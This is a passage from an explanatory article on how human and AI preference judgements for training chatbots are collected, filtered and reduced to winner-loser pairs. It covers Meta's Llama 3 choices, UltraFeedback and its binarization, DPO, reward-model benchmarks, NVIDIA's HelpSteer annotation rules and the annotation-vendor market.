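Editing probably helped with a problem that grew during work on Llama 2. As the models improved, annotators marked more pairs as "negligibly better" and fewer as "significantly better", because both answers were good. Such pairs add little to a reward model's training, and many would go unused under Llama 3's rules. Editing adds an answer that the annotator thinks is better than either.

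An edit also contains much more than a rank, because comparing the two texts shows which sentence was wrong and what should have replaced it. The reward model trains on the edited text, but the only label the loss uses for that text is its place in the ranking. Meta also assumes that every edit is an improvement. People did not always prefer the edited version in OpenAI's summarisation study, so some of Meta's edited answers may be ranked wrongly. Edits do meet the first two conditions for lasting in production, since Meta collected them as a regular part of its data work and trained a released model on them. One generation of models isn't enough evidence to tell whether they meet the third.

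Later work gives the filter some support. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on three sets of 5,000 answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset scored by AI models. The results got worse as the scores in each pair got closer. When two answers are closely matched, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.

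They also found a use for the closest pairs by training the model to imitate the better answer in each one. The resulting model scored 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark with an AI judge, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO on all the data. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, it scored 16.6%, below plain DPO's 20.4%. Treating more of the pairs this way also lowered the AlpacaEval score. So Meta had a good reason to keep close pairs out of DPO, but it may have discarded some useful answers with them.

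The case for keeping slight preferences out of the reward model is weaker, since low-confidence comparisons had still helped OpenAI's. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how reliable such preferences are in HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset with several human judgements per pair. They set aside one annotator's judgement and looked at pairs where all the others had picked the same winner. The remaining annotator agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak on average, and 100% of the time when they were stronger. These figures show that some slight preferences are reliable, but not that they are reliable in general, because pairs on which the others disagreed were left out.

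### Did scale make preference strength redundant?

A reward model can learn something about how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another, even if the labels record only which answer won. If answers with a serious factual mistake lose more consistently than answers with slightly clumsy wording, Bradley–Terry fitting will give them lower scores. This takes many comparisons of similar answers, and Meta had over a million. With that much data, ratings of preference strength would mostly repeat what the model could already infer.

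Research on smaller datasets gives this explanation some support. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to give larger score differences to stronger preferences, using only the order of the strengths, not their sizes. They used MultiPref, a dataset of about 5,300 prompts with four annotators per comparison. When they measured strength by how many of the four agreed, their method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match an ordinary reward model on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. Information about strength can therefore make up for having fewer comparisons, so a company with plenty of comparisons needs that information less.

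The same experiments suggest that annotators' own marks are a poor measure of preference strength. With all the data, using agreement between annotators improved the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, while using their marks of "slight" or "clear" improved it by only 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that self-reported strength is noisy, and that their method could make little use of it because the two marks were unevenly distributed. This partly supports Meta's decision to simplify, since its margin relied on such marks. For the same reason, Meta's result is weak evidence about better measures of strength. However, getting four judgements of every pair would cost far more than asking one person for an extra click.

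Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found evidence against the idea that more data makes preference strength redundant. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback with DPO, using the differences between the AI-generated scores as margins. With 5,000 pairs, its answers beat those of plain DPO 56.9% of the time. With the full dataset, about 12 times as large, they won 61.3% of the time, whereas the advantage should have shrunk if strength had become redundant. But even the full dataset is tiny compared with Meta's, and the judge was a reward model that was also trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, the advantage on the full dataset was within the margin of error.

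These experiments also raise a doubt about how Meta measured the benefit. With the full dataset, the margins raised accuracy on test pairs only from 71.2% to 71.9%, a gain similar to that in Llama 2, yet the judge rated the answers noticeably better. Another version of the method reached 80.0% accuracy but won only 57.8% of the time. Accuracy depends on which of two answers has the higher score, while a margin mainly changes how far apart the scores are. Touvron and colleagues assumed that a more accurate reward model would lead directly to a better chatbot, and their published test of the margin measured only accuracy. If Meta judged the margin the same way for Llama 3, it could have missed some of the benefit.

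The filter makes the scale explanation harder to assess. With all four strengths in the data, the larger margins ran from 0 to 3. With only the top two, they would have been 2 and 3, and the smaller ones two thirds and 1, which hardly distinguish one pair from another. Meta doesn't say whether it tested the margin before or after it started discarding the weaker pairs, so the filter may account for some of the decline it attributes to data. Meta also doesn't say how much the data grew, since it gives the percentage of Llama 3's comparisons of each type but no total. To separate the two effects, Meta would need to publish results with and without the margin at several dataset sizes, using the same filter throughout.

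### Did simplicity win?

The Llama 3 team lists managing complexity as one of its three main concerns, along with data and scale. It says it chose relatively simple training methods partly for this reason, over reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, which it describes as less stable and harder to scale. It also found that DPO needed less computation than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

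However, the margin added little work. It takes one subtraction per pair, and removing it saved no annotation work because annotators still marked preference strength. Meta also added the editing step, which takes annotators much longer than ticking a box. If Meta had only wanted a simpler process, it would have cut the strength question and left out the edits.

Simplicity may have mattered indirectly, through the change of training method. PPO uses the size of each reward, so the spacing between scores affects what the policy learns. Llama 3 used its reward model mostly for rejection sampling. The policy generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, the reward model selected the best, and Meta trained the next version to imitate it. Only the top answer matters in this method, so an answer that wins by 0.1 has the same effect as one that wins by 3. The DPO stage that followed didn't use the reward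 model's scores. A margin could still have helped the reward model rank answers correctly, but there was much less reason to adjust the spacing between scores. Meta doesn't mention this, but it would explain why the margin's shrinking gain was no longer worth keeping.

Meta could have put a margin into the DPO loss instead, and its list of changes to DPO doesn't include one. Khorasani and colleagues tried it with the human strength marks in HelpSteer3. Their judge, again a reward model, compared the results with plain DPO on two sets of prompts:

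| Method | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin for each strength | 50.5% and 50.6% | 58.1% and 54.8% |
| SimPO, which ignores strength but adjusts for length | 54.1% and 51.2% | 61.0% and 58.9% |
| Margin, adjusted for length and for each prompt's uncertainty | 62.6% and 61.5% | 68.0% and 65.3% |

A simple margin like Meta's had no measurable effect on the small model and helped the larger one a little. SimPO, which doesn't use the marks for strength, did better than the simple margin in every test. The best method did use them, but it also adjusted for length and used a separate network to estimate how far to trust the margin on each prompt. Without that network, the 8-billion-parameter model won only 56.6% of the time on the larger set of prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

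These results make Meta's decision look reasonable for the margin it had tried, but they don't show that preference strength is worthless. The methods that benefit most from it need either several annotators per pair or extra models, and that added complexity is a real argument against them.

Other developers have kept experimenting. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the recipe for INF-ORM, a 2024 reward model. GPT-4o judged how much better each winning answer was, and the recipe assigns 10 to "much better", 3 to "better" and 1 to "slightly better". The 2026 paper's method, like one NVIDIA has used, multiplies the loss by such numbers instead of subtracting them. A mistake on a "much better" pair therefore adds ten times as much to the loss as the same mistake on a "slightly better" one.

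### Feedback after Llama 3

Meta's next detailed account of feedback in a product, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), concerns user behaviour. It covers the social chat models in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta developed from Llama 3.1 over 15 generations. Meta trained reward models to estimate engagement, meaning how much people use the product, and used data from real users and internal sources. Between July 2024 and April 2025, it ran seven-day A/B tests on new versions. Seven of the eight newly deployed models increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 19.4% on Meta's measure of engagement depth.

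Besides engagement, Meta measured how often the models followed instructions, which rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and how often they violated them, which fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But the reward models now predicted what users would do instead of an annotator's opinion of an answer. Meta has also experimented with users' heart reactions as a reward, and it entered a chat-tuned version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard that ranks models by votes. Users who keep chatting, tap a heart or vote for an answer don't explain why, and unlike Meta's annotators, they don't correct the answer afterwards.

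## UltraFeedback and the tools that expect a winner and a loser

Few developers can afford to collect over a million human comparisons, as Meta did. Most start from public datasets and free training software, which usually represent a preference as a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. UltraFeedback is one of the most widely used public datasets, and its original version contained far more than a winner and a loser for each prompt.

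### What GPT-4 recorded

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the model admitted what it didn't know) and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for each rating. In a separate request, it critiqued each answer, suggested improvements and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

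That makes ten pieces of feedback per answer and 40 per prompt. GPT-4's feedback was about as reliable as a person's. On 400 pairs of answers, it agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other. Random guessing would give 33%, because the judges could pick either answer or call a tie.

The researchers reduced the feedback themselves when they trained a reward model, UltraRM. They averaged each answer's four ratings and compared the answers to each prompt, which gave them 340,025 chosen/rejected pairs. But they used the difference between the two averages in each pair as a margin in the loss, as Meta had done with preference strength.

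They also trained a version on the overall scores instead of the averages. Across four sets of human preferences, it predicted the preferred answer 69.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the version trained on averages. Most of the gap came from one set that neither version had trained on. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating the aspects separately may be more precise. They also point out that GPT-4 saw all four answers together when it rated the aspects but only one at a time when it gave overall scores, so the separate ratings may not explain the gap.

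### One record, field by field

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used UltraFeedback to train a small chatbot called Zephyr. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe "binarizing" the data by labeling the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They picked the rejected answer at random, instead of taking the worst one, to increase variety and make the training task harder.

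One prompt in UltraFeedback asks for the best time of day to take vitamin D. The answers came from Falcon-40B-Instruct, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and UltraLM-13B. Suppose the rule marks Llama 2's answer as chosen and Falcon's as rejected.

| Field | Content for this prompt | After the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The vitamin D question | Kept |
| Answers | Four | Two kept |
| Instruction-following ratings | 3, 4, 5 and 5, in the order above | Averaged to find the winner, then dropped |
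| Ratings on the other three aspects | Twelve numbers | Averaged to find the winner, then dropped |
| Rationales | Sixteen, including a complaint that Falcon's answer lacks detail | Dropped |
| Critiques | Four, with suggestions | Dropped |
| Overall scores | Four numbers from 1 to 10 | Not used by the rule |

Falcon's answer is two sentences long. Llama 2's opens with a cheerful greeting, gives a numbered list of four suggestions and twice advises the user to consult a professional. GPT-4 marked Falcon's answer down for lack of detail, but the pair is just as consistent with a preference for greetings, numbered lists or length. A model trained on many such pairs can learn which of these features mattered only from the other pairs.

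UltraLM's answer also got a 5 for instruction-following. The random draw could have made it the rejected answer, and the pair would count as much as one with a clear loser. The rule also takes only one pair per prompt, so it produces less than a fifth as many pairs as Cui and colleagues used for UltraRM.

Lambert, one of Zephyr's developers, calls this kind of reduction the most common practice. The first suggested exercise in his textbook's chapter on reward models is to train a Bradley–Terry model on UltraFeedback, so newcomers to the field learn the same practice.

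### The answers that wrongly scored 10

In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, sorted the converted data by score and read some of the top answers, many of which were bad. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, GPT-4 had written highly negative critiques of these answers, yet most had the maximum overall score of 10. The company narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

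The errors had carried over into Zephyr's training data. The rule in Zephyr's paper was to use the mean of the four ratings, but Argilla found that the data had used the overall scores instead. Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the ratings and trained its own model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe.

UltraFeedback's maintainers repaired the original dataset later that December. Many of the 10s should have been 1s, and the maintainers used the aspect ratings to find them. If an answer's ratings averaged 2 or less, they changed its overall score to 1. If the average was above 4, they left the 10 alone. They had the remaining answers rescored using the original critiques. They could not have made these repairs with only the chosen/rejected pairs.

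Switching from overall scores to average ratings changed the chosen answer for about half the prompts. The error explains little of this, because 2,000 bad scores can affect at most about 3% of the prompts. Some of the other changes probably come from ties, and the rest from real differences between two summaries of the same model's judgments. Building the pairs required choosing one of these summaries, and the pairs don't show that the other would often have produced a different winner.

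The switch barely affected the benchmark results. Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-part questions. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, Notus won 91.4% of the time and Zephyr 90.6%, a difference smaller than the standard error. The competing answers may often have been about equally good, or these benchmarks may be too coarse to show the difference. Either way, the results give developers little reason to worry about how they choose the winners.

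### Why DPO needs two answers

Zephyr learned from its pairs through DPO, which starts from the usual RLHF goal of a high average reward minus a penalty weighted by β. For any reward, the policy that best meets this goal satisfies

reward of an answer = β × ln(its probability under the policy / its probability under the starting model) + C

C depends on the prompt and on the rewards of every possible answer to it, so nobody can calculate it. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels out of the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. This leaves a loss that developers can calculate from the two models' probabilities:

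d = β × [ln(probability ratio of chosen answer) − ln(probability ratio of rejected answer)]

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−d)]

Before training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so both ratios are 1, d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Zephyr's developers set β to 0.1. With that setting, the loss falls to 0.31 when d reaches 1, which requires the chosen answer's ratio to be about 22,000 times the rejected one's. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens (words or parts of words), raising the probability of each by about 5% is enough, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

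Ordinary DPO can't use a single answer with a rating of 4, because C would remain in the formula. It can use two answers with ratings of 5 and 3, and the difference of 2 could serve as a margin. The mathematics explains why DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but not why developers discard the ratings. Other methods don't need a second answer, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Lambert mentions and which learns from individual answers marked good or bad.

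DPO became popular largely because it was cheap and worked well. Training Zephyr typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors and required no human annotation or generation of new answers during training. Tunstall and colleagues report that Zephyr beat Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, a model ten times its size, by 7.34 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, though it was much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding.

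GPT-4 had supplied the training preferences and also judged both chat benchmarks, so Zephyr had in effect been trained to suit its judge. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* notes that more DPO on UltraFeedback kept raising scores on benchmarks like AlpacaEval. A small team needed little more than a dataset of preference pairs to rank well on these leaderboards.

### What the software accepts

Zephyr's developers used TRL, Hugging Face's free training library. Other common options in 2025 included verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning that began at ByteDance, and the paid fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Together AI, which let customers adapt a model to their own data. Their 2025 formats were as follows:

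| Tool | Fields for a preference | Rewards in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Prompt, chosen answer, rejected answer; optional margin when training a reward model | One number per answer from each reward function; TRL adds them with weights |
| verl | – | One number, or a set of named values of which only "score" affects training by default |
| OpenAI | Input, preferred output, non-preferred output | One number from each grader; a formula combines several graders |
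| Together AI | Same as OpenAI | – |

None of the standard preference formats has a field for four aspect ratings or a critique. TRL's optional margin lets a developer keep one extra number per pair, but the two commercial services didn't offer this option.

The reinforcement learning tools are more flexible. A developer can write separate reward functions for correctness, safety and length, and the tool combines them just before it updates the policy, at point 4. OpenAI's formula didn't have to be a sum, but it did have to produce one number. A customer could, for example, take the lower of two scores so that a high score for style couldn't make up for a low one for accuracy.

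These formats matter most to small teams and to customers of the paid services, who cannot change their code. They explain much less of why OpenAI or Meta would use a single score, since both have engineers to write their own training software.

But large labs face a related problem. Lambert describes annotation contracts that deliver new data every week. The buyer has to train on each batch quickly to find out what to ask for in the next one, and data that doesn't fit the existing training process often goes stale and is wasted. A lab that wants richer feedback therefore has to build the software for it before the first delivery, without knowing whether the feedback will help.

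Developers can also drop the detail before anyone records it, to save money. Argilla's distilabel, a tool for generating feedback with AI models, can produce all four of UltraFeedback's ratings. But in its tutorial on reproducing the dataset, Argilla asks for a single overall rating to reduce the number of paid requests to OpenAI. The tutorial is only a small test, and Argilla recommends using the four aspects for a more faithful copy. For anyone who keeps the cheaper setting, the reduction happens at point 1 instead of point 2.

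### Are the discarded ratings worth keeping?

The best evidence against detailed ratings comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, who compared six ways of asking an AI judge for feedback. They used each method to label answers to the same prompts, turned the labels into the same number of pairs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. These are some of the average scores on five benchmarks:

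| What the judge did | Average after training |
|---|---|
| Gave each answer one overall score | 43.45 |
| Scored two answers side by side | 41.47 |
| Did the same with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Did the same with detailed guidelines for the task | 40.33 |

The simplest method worked best, and detailed guidelines made the results slightly worse. He and colleagues suggest that checklists restrict the judge too much, but they tried detailed guidelines only with side-by-side scoring, which already did worse than scoring answers separately. And because every label was reduced to a chosen/rejected pair, more detailed feedback could help only by changing which answer won. The experiment is a good argument for asking simple questions if training will use only pairs, but it doesn't test what a model could learn from the details themselves.

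The same study also found scores useful for selecting pairs. The best pairs had high scores and a moderate gap of 2 or 3 points on a scale from 0 to 9. Selecting such pairs, and including some answers from the model being trained, raised the average by 2.46 points. A developer who has only the winners and losers would have to score the answers again to select pairs this way.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rescore five public preference datasets, partly because several recorded only which answer had won and not by how much. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model's scores matched the recorded winner only 70–80% of the time. The researchers used these scores and other new labels to select pairs from all five datasets. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, but models trained on it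 did better on key benchmarks.

A disagreement with a reward model isn't necessarily an error in the data, since the reward model has its own biases. Still, the result shows that even developers who train only on pairs can benefit from information beyond the pairs. UltraFeedback included much of the information needed to tell good pairs from doubtful ones from the start.

### RewardBench and its successor

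RewardBench, the standard test for reward models, has the same format as the training data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI released it in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and covers ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety or reasoning. A reward model gets an item right if it rates the better answer higher, so random guessing scores 50%.

RewardBench 2 followed in 2025. Most items have one good answer and three worse ones, which reduces the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The new categories include factual accuracy and following precise instructions. In one category, questions have several correct answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above the wrong ones without separating the correct ones too widely. Results in this category therefore depend partly on the size of the gaps between scores, as well as their order.

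The original test requires a model to name a winner, not to produce a score, so it also works for an AI judge that writes out its reasoning before choosing. But a reward model with separate outputs for accuracy, safety and style has to combine them first, and the result depends on how it combines them.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) compares the recorded winners in UltraFeedback with scores from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores an answer on many qualities and then combines the scores into one. On 500 random pairs from the binarized dataset, ArmoRM's combined score agreed with the recorded winner 74.6% of the time, but its safety score agreed only 45.2% of the time. A leaderboard based on these pairs would rate the same model as fairly good or as worse than chance, depending on which of the two scores its developers submitted.

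The study interprets this as a sign that UltraFeedback's pairs favour helpfulness over safety. That seems too strong, as 45.2% is only slightly below chance. The pairs probably just contain little information about safety. GPT-4 never rated the answers for safety, so there was no safety rating for binarizing to discard, and Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety-related conversations.

There are still good reasons to test reward models this way. Scoring a few thousand pairs takes minutes or hours, whereas training a policy with each candidate reward model would take far more compute. Everybody can use the same pairs and get comparable results. Reward models that do well on human preference pairs can also be useful in practice. When Cui and colleagues used UltraRM to pick the best of 16 answers from a chatbot, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 76.5% to 91.5%, though GPT-4 had again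 both supplied feedback for training and judged the results.

Accuracy is a less reliable guide to how well a reward model works in training. He et al. labelled training pairs with a specialised reward model that scored 94.3% on RewardBench and with a general-purpose Llama model that scored 84.0%. The Llama model's labels led to better results on every benchmark. The RewardBench 2 paper reports that scores on its benchmark tracked how well reward models pick the best of several answers. The link was weaker for reinforcement learning, where results also depended heavily on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models.

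RewardBench therefore puts only mild pressure on developers to use single scores. They can easily combine several outputs into one, and NVIDIA has reached the top of the leaderboard with a reward model that predicts five separate ratings. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether each rating is accurate, so a company that cares mainly about its ranking has little reason to pay for the extra ratings unless they also help the model pick the better response.

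## How annotation vendors collect and check judgements

AI developers buy much of their human feedback from annotation vendors, companies that recruit annotators, give them tasks and check their work. Most of the contracts are private. The best public record comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which hired Scale AI to collect a series of datasets called HelpSteer. Scale AI was also one of OpenAI's suppliers for InstructGPT. NVIDIA released the HelpSteer data along with its instructions to annotators and its rules for which judgements to keep.

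### What the annotator does

In the task that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe, the annotator reads a prompt and two answers. The annotator rates each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then picks one of seven options:

| Option | Stored as |
|---|---|
| Response 1 is much better, better or slightly better | −3, −2 or −1 |
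| Response 2 is slightly better, better or much better | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Neither response is valid | −100 |

Finally, the annotator explains the choice in writing. The last option is for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. In an example from the guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

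NVIDIA left out a tie option so that annotators would look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. This partly worked. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But some annotators picked a winner and then wrote that the answers were equally good.

The guidelines also settled many trade-offs in advance. Annotators had to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal. They could mark an answer "slightly better" only if both followed the instructions and got the facts right equally well. If only one answer was correct, they had to mark it "much better". So the strength of a preference partly depends on what kind of fault the annotator found. Under these guidelines, a developer who discarded slight preferences,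 as Meta did for Llama 3, would mostly lose judgements about style.

The instructions for the next dataset were longer, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces them in full. Besides the ratings, annotators had to consider twelve yes/no boxes for each answer, such as "contains repetitions". They wrote 50 to 250 words to justify each answer's helpfulness rating and 10 to 50 to justify the preference. For each comparison, they therefore wrote 110 to 550 words after reading a conversation and two answers that together averaged about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. They could look up facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools. NVIDIA doesn't give the time per task, but choosing the better answer must have taken only a small part of it.

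### Staffing and review

NVIDIA's demands on its vendors grew with each dataset:

| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) | HelpSteer3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 200, all in the US | About 1,000, all in the US | Over 6,400, in 77 countries and regions |
| Annotators per item | 1 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Size after filtering | 37,120 answers | 10,681 pairs of answers | 40,476 pairs of answers |
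| Vendor | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI, plus Translated for languages other than English |

To annotate the original HelpSteer dataset, candidates had to show that their English was good enough and take a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) report that at least two people at Scale reviewed every annotation, software ran further checks, and NVIDIA then did its own review. Annotators rated each answer separately because the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of answers.

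Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that agreement between annotators was crucial for training in their early tests. They had three people rate each answer, and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Each answer had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth of the answers must have needed the extra two. Annotators also saw two answers to the same prompt, one after the other, which helped them rate consistently.

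Scale also removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Between them, Scale and NVIDIA excluded about half of all annotations.

### From 0.489 to 0.878

NVIDIA measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' marks on the same item) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

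A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Squaring the difference between two marks makes large disagreements count for much more. Marks of −3 and 3 differ by 6 and add 36 to the sum, while marks of −1 and 1 differ by 2 and add 4.

The raw preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.489, so annotators' squared disagreement was about half of what chance would produce. NVIDIA then processed each comparison in four steps:

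1. Keep the three marks that are closest together.
2. Discard the comparison if the highest and lowest of the three differ by more than 2.
3. Average the three marks and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave the comparison out of training if the result is 0.

Kappa rose to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the last. Together, the two rounds of discarding removed about 30% of the comparisons. Here is how the rules treat three sets of marks, the first two of which are NVIDIA's own examples:

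| Marks | Three closest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | They differ by 4, so NVIDIA discards the comparison |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | The average rounds to 0, so NVIDIA doesn't train on the comparison |
| −3, −3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | NVIDIA stores a 2, meaning that Response 2 is better |

In the top row, one annotator thought Response 1 was much better and another thought Response 2 was. The dataset loses the whole comparison, including the evidence that people can have strong and opposite reactions to this pair. In the bottom row, two of the five annotators strongly preferred Response 1, but the stored label doesn't show this.

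The second step can't discard any comparison with five valid marks, including the one in the bottom row, however deeply the annotators disagree. With five marks and no ties, at least three annotators must favour the same answer, and their marks never differ by more than 2.

The rules also ensured that in every comparison NVIDIA trained on, all the remaining annotators had picked the same winner. Marks on opposite sides can pass the second step only if they are −1 and 1, and any mixture of those rounds to 0. The final kappa therefore reflects only disagreements about strength. If annotators always agreed on the winner, each answer won half the time, and everyone chose the strength at random, kappa would still be between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on whether the missing 0 counts as a step on the scale. So most of the 0.878 could come from the selection.

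Wang and colleagues used these rules to avoid training on pairs for which they could not confidently estimate a "ground-truth preference", and they expected near-ties to add noise. An even split is also of little use when the loss function requires a winner. But uncertain comparisons had helped in OpenAI's summarisation study.

NVIDIA selected the annotators' written reasons in a similar way. It collected 24,698 usable reasons, averaging about 100 words each. Its main set keeps one for each of 6,618 comparisons, always from an annotator whose mark matched the final label. NVIDIA also released the full collection, which includes the dissenters' reasons.

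### Paying for agreement

Vendors and their customers need a way to detect careless work, and agreement between annotators is easy to calculate. But using it to judge quality also penalises people with unusual tastes. Suppose one annotator in five prefers short answers, the rest prefer long ones, and two answers differ only in length. On such pairs, an annotator who prefers short answers will agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 20% of the time, while someone who clicks at random will agree 50% of the time. A vendor that removes the annotators with the lowest agreement will therefore remove those who sincerely prefer short answers before those who click at random.

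Filtering the comparisons can also remove most traces of a minority preference from the data. If a fifth of annotators prefer the short answer and three annotators judge each pair, the short answer would win 10.4% of majority votes. If the company keeps only unanimous comparisons, the short answer would win 1.5% of them.

The same pressure could lead a buyer to ask annotators about fewer qualities. After all filtering, HelpSteer2's kappa was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. A buyer who cared only about agreement would drop the last three. The remaining two had a correlation of 0.94, so the buyer would have something close to a single score before training began. NVIDIA kept all five. The low kappa for coherence may partly be an artefact of how little the answers varied, since nearly all were coherent.

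High agreement can also come from shared training. In HelpSteer3, Scale's annotators most often said that one answer was "better", while Translated's leaned towards slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have taught its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier because they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. However, Scale's annotators also gave strong judgements on the coding prompts, which came from that same collection. This makes it more likely that the vendor affects the judgements, although coding answers may differ more in quality. If the vendor does have an effect, a company that uses preference strength in training is partly training its model on the vendor's habits.

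### Noise or real differences?

The case for treating disagreement as noise rests partly on how agreement between HelpSteer2's annotators improved. Kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465 at first. NVIDIA and Scale then clarified points the guidelines had left open, such as whether an answer's coherence depends on earlier parts of the conversation. People who read an instruction differently will disagree even if they want the same things. By the end of Scale's checks, kappa had reached 0.706. But by then NVIDIA was also keeping only the three closest annotations and Scale had removed annotators who often disagreed, so it is unclear how much the clearer instructions contributed.

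Zhang and colleagues, including three of the NVIDIA researchers behind HelpSteer, went back to HelpSteer2's unfiltered ratings and found that in 15% of all pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who clearly preferred it. They attribute most disagreements to taste or to unclear prompts. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. One answer was a server's description of itself, and the other imitated the command line that a real server would show. Annotators could reasonably differ about which the user wanted.

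This evidence is limited because the researchers inferred the reasons by reading the answers, and a difference in length may be easy to see without being the actual reason. The researchers' agreement with each other on the causes was moderate, with an ordinary kappa of 0.58 for the HelpSteer2 sample. Some of the disagreements in that sample also came from errors in the answers.

Disagreement between annotators probably includes both mistakes and real differences in judgement. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA accept this, and allowed helpfulness ratings to differ by up to 2 points because some differences come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences". Beyond that limit, their filter removes both kinds of disagreement.

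Most of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 concern style, and a company can reasonably choose one default style for its chatbot. Losing the record of disagreements about safety would matter more. In MultiPref, the other dataset that Zhang and colleagues studied, 16% of the sampled disagreements involved safety and 20% involved two different ways of refusing a request. Both figures were zero for HelpSteer2. NVIDIA had told annotators to flag unsafe content, which may have kept such cases out of the data.

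### The market in 2025 and 2026

By the time of HelpSteer3, NVIDIA required specialist annotators, with a relevant degree to judge science answers and experience as software engineers to judge code. Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also still hiring human experts, either directly or through vendors such as Scale and Surge AI.

Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, grew quickly by supplying such people. Felicis, one of its investors, says Mercor provided Scale with more than 1,000 engineers in an early deal. Mercor's recruitment material offers to connect lawyers, doctors and engineers with AI labs, and says that all of the top five labs use it and that its annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $500 million in 17 months. These are marketing claims, but there is independent evidence about its customers. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI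 Companies, Documents Show*, by Weinberg and Hornstein, reports from financial documents that Mercor depends heavily on the companies that build the main AI models. A vendor that depends on a few large customers has to sell whatever kind of feedback they want.

Labs' orders to annotation vendors are also trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports that Scale sued Mercor in September 2025. Scale alleged that a former manager had downloaded more than 100 documents, including customer strategies, while in contact with Mercor. Disputes like this help explain why outsiders know so little about what labs order.

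### From comparisons to rubrics

Mercor says demand is moving towards rubrics, weighted lists of criteria that developers can turn into rewards. TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025) summarises an interview in which Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described experts designing rubrics for work such as financial analysis. Foody has an interest in promoting rubrics, but workers' accounts support the claim that labs are buying them.

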